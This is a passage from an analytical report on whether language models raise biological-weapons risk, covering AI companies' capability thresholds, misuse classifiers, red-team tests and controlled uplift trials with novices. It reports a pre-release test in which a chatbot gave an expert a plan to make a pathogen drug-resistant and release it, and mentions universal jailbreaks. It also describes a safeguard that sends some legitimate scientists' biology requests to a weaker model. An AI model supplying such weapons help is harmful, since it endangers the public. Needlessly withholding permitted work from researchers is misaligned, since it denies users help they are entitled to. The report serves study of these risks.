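The experts also widened the list of concerns. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity specialists, who described misuse that had little to do with conventional weapons, including damage to ecosystems, harm to ethnic minorities and disruption of laboratories. Casagrande wanted to keep AI developers from taking too narrow a view, but the companies' formal rules were much narrower than his list.

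### From test results to thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, less than two months after its report on the biology tests. The policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, ASL-2 applies to ordinary models and ASL-3 to models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons or doing research autonomously. OpenAI followed in December with a Preparedness Framework that also tracked CBRN risks.

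The order of events suggests that the tests shaped Anthropic's policy, but the company may well have been drafting it during the tests. Both companies have since rewritten their capability thresholds. The table paraphrases the two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the definition of "High" capability that OpenAI was using in June 2025, as quoted by BGR.

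| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model would enable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recently qualified scientists | Developing and using a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists |
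| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating biological or chemical threats |

The thresholds reflect how biosecurity researchers think, since each describes a kind of attacker and what that attacker lacks, much as Sandbrink had done in 2023. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses an unusual baseline, which is what the team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline avoids a problem with measuring a new model's uplift over freely available models. If those models keep improving, the uplift could shrink to nothing even as attackers become more capable.

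OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities as one of three categories the company tracks. By September 2025, every safety framework from a frontier AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic found this striking because language models are generalists and a company could have put another threat first. Anthropic gave two reasons for its own focus on biology: a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had already weakened some of the material barriers. Later frameworks could borrow from earlier ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that each company reached this view independently.

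### What "could not rule out" means

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Opus 4 did so much better on the key tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

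That wording follows from Anthropic's rules for choosing safeguards. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model past a threshold needed stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could not tell whether a model was far enough away, it also had to use stronger safeguards.

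A small calculation with invented numbers shows why someone might want such a rule. Suppose the burden of strong safeguards is 1 unit, and the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them is 50. The safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. A company that thinks the chance is 10% should add them, even though it also thinks the model is probably harmless. Any rule of this kind will treat some harmless models as if they were dangerous, and its designers accept that.

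A model can therefore trigger the rule either because it has improved or because the tests can no longer show convincingly that it falls short. Anthropic had run into this difficulty by October 2024. Its first policy called for a safety margin between the model being tested and the next danger level, but Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. OpenAI has a related problem. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the test results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

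ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user, shows how far a rating can move without much change in scores. In June 2025 OpenAI still rated its o3 model below High. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reported that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach that level. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI as saying it would not "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before choosing its safeguards. On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

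*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, found that the new system performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, though the system's extra tools may still have justified the higher rating. Readers could easily take "High" to mean that OpenAI had found a dangerous jump in ability, and some journalists did. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said the rating meant that the model *can* give novices meaningful assistance, which is more than OpenAI had claimed.

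Biosecurity specialists generally have reason to favor a precautionary trigger, because waiting for proof might mean waiting for an outbreak. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but raised questions about how the company would vet researchers who needed fuller access and how quickly it could detect abuse.

The activation came 22 months after Anthropic warned that the danger might be two to three years away. The timing does not confirm the forecast, because Anthropic made the forecast, designed the rule and judged the result, and it concluded that it did not know whether the danger had arrived. In April 2026 the company made a stronger judgement, concluding that Claude Mythos Preview had *likely* crossed the threshold for known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of its findings. This conclusion is about what the model can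 do, but it is based on tests, not on anyone having made a weapon.

### What the safeguards cover

Anthropic deliberately kept the protections for Opus 4 narrow. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's replies and block certain content about CBRN weapons. They target sustained help with a whole weapons project rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The company was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model, since a thief could run it without the classifiers.

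Companies also need to check that their rules are working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological and chemical filters had not covered the traffic of contractors who rated and tested its models between May 2025 and April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put the number of people with such access at about 50,000 and the number of exchanges at 133 million. Anthropic later had another model search the records, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. The review found little sign that anyone exploited the gap, but for eleven months the company was wrong about how much its main safeguard covered.

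Later safeguards went further. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the system pass certain biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of product management describing this as "deliberately more conservative", which meant that some legitimate scientists would get the weaker model too. Harmful requests can be hard to distinguish from legitimate research. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports a case of misuse, disclosed that September, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

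### Looser promises and a pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had withdrawn its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and that the new policy required nothing to be done before a release.

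Protections against biological risk remained firmer than this criticism might suggest. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards for known weapons, and to have equally strong safeguards over a wider range of uses for novel ones. The industry recommendation for novel weapons is stricter, though, and calls for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat the safeguards or misuse a stolen model.

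Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons again in May 2026. The threshold had referred to a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires that a model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Read literally, the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team a great deal of time without being able to replace its hardest-to-find member.

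On 30 November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause was separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted that time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

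The pause shows that the quality of filters, which were still experimental in 2023, can now delay a product. It also partly addresses Mowshowitz's point, since Anthropic did hold models back, although its policy did not require it to. Biology may not have been the deciding factor, as Amodei referred to misuse in general and cyberattacks were a pressing concern by then. OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model that summer because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Companies had begun to apply a form of caution to hacking that they first used for biology.

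### Relman's test and the companies' replies

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, told The New York Times that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and then set out a plan for releasing it in public. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He was most disturbed that the chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask.

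The company added some safeguards after his test, but Relman thought they were not enough. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, and he asked the newspaper to leave out the details because he feared they could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot check how accurate the plan was or whether the added safeguards worked.

The New York Times also obtained more than a dozen conversations from other experts, including Esvelt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had judged the information in Esvelt's conversations with an earlier model to be harmless and publicly available, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a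 person would need to act.

Sanderford's distinction is fair, and it is the same as the one between a good answer and uplift. Relman is an expert, so his reaction is good evidence that the chatbot's plan was not nonsense, but much weaker evidence that a novice could have carried it out. The companies' reply also has weaknesses, because they were judging their own products and had already accepted in their rules that a lack of proof was not a sufficient reason to go without safeguards.

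### What the experts added

Anthropic had decided to study biology before Gryphon's experts saw its models, and it could have written some rule about weapons without them, but it could not have judged the models' answers as well. Casagrande reported that a colleague who had done postdoctoral research on a virus with pandemic potential found that the models could solve common laboratory problems at postdoctoral level. Few software engineers would have recognised that. Casagrande was also "surprised and dismayed" by what the models knew, which suggests that he had not simply set out to confirm what he or his client already believed.

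Experts also changed particular decisions. Esvelt, who has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so it would refuse to discuss a specific threat to agriculture. In his view, companies can't fix such a problem unless an expert warns them. But Relman's case shows that a tester can only advise. The company decides which warnings to act on and when a fix is good enough, and it usually decides what the public hears.

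The experts' most lasting contribution may be the tests, since the results determine when the rules apply. *SecureBio*, a profile of the nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, lists several tests the nonprofit helped develop for Anthropic, some with Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon's business in 2024. An organisation that both writes a company's tests and assesses its models may find it hard to remain an outsider. SecureBio evidently saw this problem, and in mid-2026 it published principles for staying independent of the developers it assesses (mattsbiodefense, *Five Things*, 2026). By the end of November, its evaluators were working inside Anthropic, with much the same access to the models as employees.

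## What benchmarks and controlled trials have found

Relman and the AI companies disagreed about whether a chatbot's alarming answers would help anyone who lacked his training. Researchers have tried to find out since 2023, first with a class exercise and written attack plans, and later by putting novices in a laboratory. Their methods have improved a great deal, but a good trial takes about a year to set up and run, and the companies have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

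### Plans on paper, 2023 and 2024

The first of these tests was Kevin Esvelt's class exercise at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students who were not scientists tested whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. In an hour, the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed to detailed protocols and troubleshooting advice. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists have credibly identified a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of many people, including some who have hardly worked in a laboratory.

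This conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise showed. No group of students did the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise cannot show uplift, and nobody tested the advice. The exercise does show that the chatbots of early 2023 would discuss the subject at length with people who could not have judged the answers.

RAND ran the first experiment with a comparison group, working with Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific. Teams of three planned a biological attack on paper. All had internet access, but only some had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. In December 2023, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams.

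The published result was more reassuring than the account senators had heard a month earlier. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), released in January, assessed the overall viability of the plans and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. The two accounts may be compatible, since better logistics need not make a scientifically poor plan much more viable. The early difference could also have been due to chance.

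OpenAI published a larger trial that January. Fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students who had taken some biology answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, with or without GPT-4, and judges marked the answers out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes this as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. The biologists' larger gain does not fit the expectation that chatbots help novices most, but with such small differences it may be due to chance.

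Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither result was conclusive. RAND had only 15 groups of three, and a team's score could depend heavily on who was in it. RAND's teams also used models that refused some requests, whereas OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Casagrande had already suggested that the models had not helped more with the science either because they made too many mistakes to support a project with many steps or because the teams did not know how to use them well. Both explanations came up again three years later, after a far bigger trial.

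### A hard virology test and two small pilots

By 2025 there was little doubt about the models' knowledge. SecureBio, Esvelt's nonprofit, had built the Virology Capabilities Test from questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer marks all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, averaged 22%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in each virologist's own speciality.

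In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims that supports. The virology test measures whether a model can recognise good advice about a problem an expert has already described. That is a real ability, and troubleshooting is a part of laboratory work that people usually learn from colleagues. But a novice has to notice the problem first and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

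Anthropic ran a series of trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would have made a plan fail. These results differ sharply from RAND's. Better models are the most likely reason, although the removal of the safeguards and the different grading may also have contributed. The trials assessed only written plans, so they did not test whether participants could carry them out.

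Anthropic's first attempt at a laboratory trial, in 2024, involved eight people and basic procedures. Claude gave no visible uplift, but there was little room for improvement because the people with only the internet also did surprisingly well. The company took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts supposed.

Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a harder task to ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the three-day task, which involved getting harmless bacteria to make a human protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, against one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the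 time. The paper reports that three of the five in the internet group had finished after a second attempt, but its own counts add up to two. Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck.

The Los Alamos researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could take in video and sound, kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The researchers recommended that future trials use a task that very few people, or none, can finish without AI, so that there is room for AI to help. This is sensible, but we also learn little from a trial if the task is so hard that hardly anyone finishes it even with AI, which is roughly what happened in the next one.

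### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions.

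There were five tasks, which together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, joined pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measured RNA. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose, and the stockroom list included things they did not need. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. Active Site reports these success rates:

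| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial began. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. This surprised many experts, who had expected AI to help a good deal.

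The more detailed results are more favorable to AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* breaks the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Its success rate in cell culture was 69%, against 55% for the control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. But that comparison leaves out people who gave up, and they may have done so for reasons connected with the help they were getting.

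The cell culture results also surprised the researchers, who had expected the task to be difficult because people normally learn from a mentor how healthy cells look and how to avoid contamination. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some of what experts call tacit knowledge may be easy to learn from videos.

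Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Participants who used AI more, or sent more images, were not measurably better at cell culture, which weakens the case that the group simply used AI badly.

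### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people in the trial succeeded, too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The success rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the other group, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed that order. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with AI cutting novices' chances to a quarter as with AI more than doubling them.

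Active Site chose the trial's size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The actual success rates were quite different, and at those rates a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, accounting for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. These are the best figures available for mid-2025 models, but the researchers turned to this analysis only because the planned one had so little statistical power.

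The trial's result is compatible with the gain forecasters expected from AI when that gain is expressed as a ratio, but not when it is expressed as a difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the experts and superforecasters they surveyed had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The ratio of these, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so the result does not refute the prediction that AI would double a novice's chances. It does refute a gain of 15 percentage points, because a standard calculation from the counts (Newcombe's method) puts the true difference between 10 points worse with AI and 7 points better.

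The upper figure can be compared with a scenario in Righetti's risk model, in which an AI raises science graduates' laboratory success by 10 percentage points within three months. The comparison is loose, since the trial was shorter and most of its participants had not graduated, but the AI models of mid-2025 apparently fell short of that mark. But even a rise from 1% to 2% would double the risk from science graduates in his model, and no trial of this size could detect it.

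The novices' work in the trial was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was also harder in some respects, since participants could not work on the problem after hours or ask another person for help.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Many people read the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects against novices with chatbots. To check this, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026). They looked at the DNA task, where participants had to work out at a computer which pieces to join and by what method before handling any materials.

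Many of the 77 people with AI were working from a flawed plan, so poor lab skills don't fully explain why so few succeeded. In the original analysis, 56 had requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used those. By the new count, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had frequently given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

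If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. The other core tasks would also still have stopped most of them. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that better advice would not have helped. Only a new trial with newer models can show how much of the gap remains.

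### Novices at a computer

The other large study of 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suggests the opposite. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background worked through written and multiple-choice questions for two months, using AI for some questions and only the internet for others. The other 47, who had technical degrees and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI.

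Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds. In plainer terms, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
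| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. These included the virology test, where people with no background in the subject beat the virologists' 22%. On the fourth test, molecular biology, novices scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. On most tests the best model did better alone than novices did with its help, which suggests that novices sometimes overruled good answers or asked poor questions. Nearly 90% of the novices gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

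Unlike on the other tasks, participants with AI had no advantage over the internet group on the long virology task. Everyone working on it received the scientific paper that the problem was based on, so perhaps much of AI's value on the other tasks lay in finding the right source. But the result is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help with it.

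Another weakness is that the written results depend on ten people, however many questions each answered. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and some questions from two of the public tests were available online. These problems seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 5% and 28%.

### How both results can be right

A person answering a question on a screen can copy the model's answer and get full marks without understanding it. In a laboratory, the person has to spend several days carrying out the answer, see what went wrong and ask again. The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while Active Site's main result counted only people who succeeded at all three long tasks, two of which most participants failed. AI could therefore make novices far more accurate on written questions while changing the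 number who complete all three tasks by only one or two.

The difference between computer work and lab work does not explain everything. Many of Active Site's participants went wrong when choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which is done at a computer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI models of about the same generation scored 78% on a task that also involved designing pieces of DNA. Those novices could program, and they were given a defined problem with everything the model needed to solve it. Active Site's participants had to work out for themselves what the problem was. A would-be attacker would have to do the same, which is a reason to give Active Site's result more weight when judging what a lone novice could do, and Zhang's more weight when judging what knowledge the models can provide.

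### Tests of newer models

The two studies used models from 2025, which were well out of date by the end of 2026. In a METR post, Luca Righetti, who helped lead Active Site's trial, notes that four new frontier models appeared while it was still running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, and thinks there is a shortage of people who can organise them, not of money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, an older biology benchmark.

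As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have put novices in a laboratory with that year's models. The closest is a planning trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with novices, also without laboratory work, which compared Beam with another developer's model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet, as is usual. This comparison makes sense because anyone can download Beam, so what matters is whether releasing it adds to the help people can already get.

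Benchmarks are quicker to run than controlled trials, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to bear on real risks. A low score used to be good evidence that a model was safe, but models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and a high score is much harder to interpret.

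Newer tests therefore try to match a working biologist's tasks more closely. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments, and test the limits of the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from 2025, assembled DNA correctly. This matters for the argument about tacit knowledge because a robot can replace some manual skill, though someone still has to own the robot, load it and notice when it jams.

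Judgement seems to be harder for the models than knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked which experiment to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The marking assumes that the laboratory's own decision was right, which is not always true.

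OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in reading the messy raw data that ordinary experiments produce. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and describes where the models still fall short. A model's ability to tell a novice why an experiment has failed depends a good deal on reading such data, a skill that older benchmarks hardly tested.

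### The forecasts of 2023

None of this evidence existed when Amodei addressed the Senate in July 2023 or when Britain held its summit that November. The evidence at the time came from the class exercise, which had no comparison group, and from Anthropic's and Gryphon's tests of how well models answered questions. The first published controlled results, in January 2024, showed no significant uplift. If concern about dangerous models put biology on the agenda in 2023, it was mostly concern about models that people expected to be built later.

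The expectation was not baseless, since Gryphon had measured real improvement between older and newer versions. The question is how good the forecasts were.

Forecasters in 2023 correctly predicted that language models would reach and then pass expert-level knowledge. Within two years, a model outscored nearly all the virologists who took a test in their own speciality. The errors that models made in 2023 were therefore not a permanent flaw of the technology.

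The forecasters' dates were too early. Casagrande thought that, unless somebody prevented it, the models of 2024 would be accurate enough to support a scientific project with many steps. In the summer of 2025, models' advice was still leading novices to use the wrong DNA in the lab, and only the models of 2026 seem to have stopped making this mistake. An error of about two years is not terrible for a forecast of this kind, but it is large for a government deciding what to do first. Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. Active Site's trial took place at the start of that period and found no large effect. Near the end of it, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had likely crossed the company's threshold for known weapons. Amodei's forecast may therefore yet look the better of the two, although he runs the company that made that judgement.

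The boldest claim, that chatbots would put pandemic agents within reach of people with hardly any training, has held up worst in testing. Two years after Soice and colleagues made it, novices in a fully stocked laboratory used much stronger models without filters and completed a simplified, harmless version of the work about 5% of the time, and novices without AI did no worse. Newer models may change this, but so far the claim is still an extrapolation from what models know to what people can do with them.

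Test results therefore support the capability explanation better for later events than for early ones. The virology scores and planning trials of 2025 came just before Anthropic's stronger safeguards, and the company cited results of this kind when it adopted them. The 2025 results cannot have caused the hearings and hiring of 2023. The explanation also implies that reassuring results should have reduced concern, yet the companies kept biology in their safety frameworks after two such results appeared within weeks of each other in January 2024. They may have been right to look at the trend rather than the latest result. But a trend persuades only people who already think that what it leads to is worth worrying about, and in 2023 those were largely the people Anthropic had hired to study the risk.

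## Why biosecurity experts disagree about language models

Biosecurity experts never all shared the fears of the specialists AI companies hired, and some of the people who know most about biological weapons think language models add little to the risk. Both sides mostly accept the same test results but disagree about how much of the work of making a weapon a person can learn from text.

### The case for tacit knowledge

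In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University in Virginia, notes that people have made this kind of prediction since the 1980s. Synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and gene editing were each supposed to put biological weapons within reach of the untrained, and now it is AI's turn. Her argument against the prediction runs roughly as follows:

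1. A written protocol leaves out skills that its authors used but could not put into words, and may not have known they had.
2. A protocol describes work in one laboratory. People elsewhere, with different water, equipment and materials, have to adapt it.
3. People without training cannot tell whether an AI's instructions are right, and even correct instructions do not give them the skill to follow them.
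4. Some of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, and no single member has all of it.
5. An agent is not yet a weapon. People still have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it, and each stage takes different skills.
6. Therefore better access to information, or help with a single stage, does little to bring a weapon closer.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was supposed to make it. The plant had extensive protocols and samples, but production still took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original. She reports that the plant chosen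 to make a Soviet smallpox weapon also failed until the designers came to help.

Stepnogorsk is good evidence for the first two premises. The staff were professionals with a state's money and better documents than any terrorist is likely to have, and the documents were not enough. Unlike a protocol, a chatbot could have answered their questions at any hour. But if the designers had never written down what they knew, a model trained on text could have supplied it only by piecing it together from other sources. The staff would still have had to run the experiments that took three of the five years, although a model might have suggested better ones.

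The example fits a small group less well. Much of the difficulty in the fifth premise arises because the Soviet Union wanted to make a military weapon on an industrial scale. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and someone trying to start an epidemic with a pathogen that does would not need a factory's output. But a small group cannot send for the designers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that covert programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning, because they have to avoid detection.

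Taken literally, the fourth premise is too strong. It implies that nobody could make a weapon alone, because no single person can hold the necessary knowledge. But the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that one scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory was responsible. If the FBI was right, one person can hold enough of the knowledge, at least after decades among colleagues who have it. The case is still consistent with a weaker version of the premise, that people mostly learn this craft from other people.

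### The case against it

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) that companies' safety assessments underestimate the danger because they assume that tacit knowledge is a barrier. RAND published a revised version in December 2025. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND version, the paper's definition of tacit knowledge implies that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody has put it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore divide technical work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials or carrying out a procedure, and ask whether a model can explain each one.

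Brent and McKelvey's historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 without any scientific training. He learned from the internet, and his notes show that following instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used to work with animal viruses.

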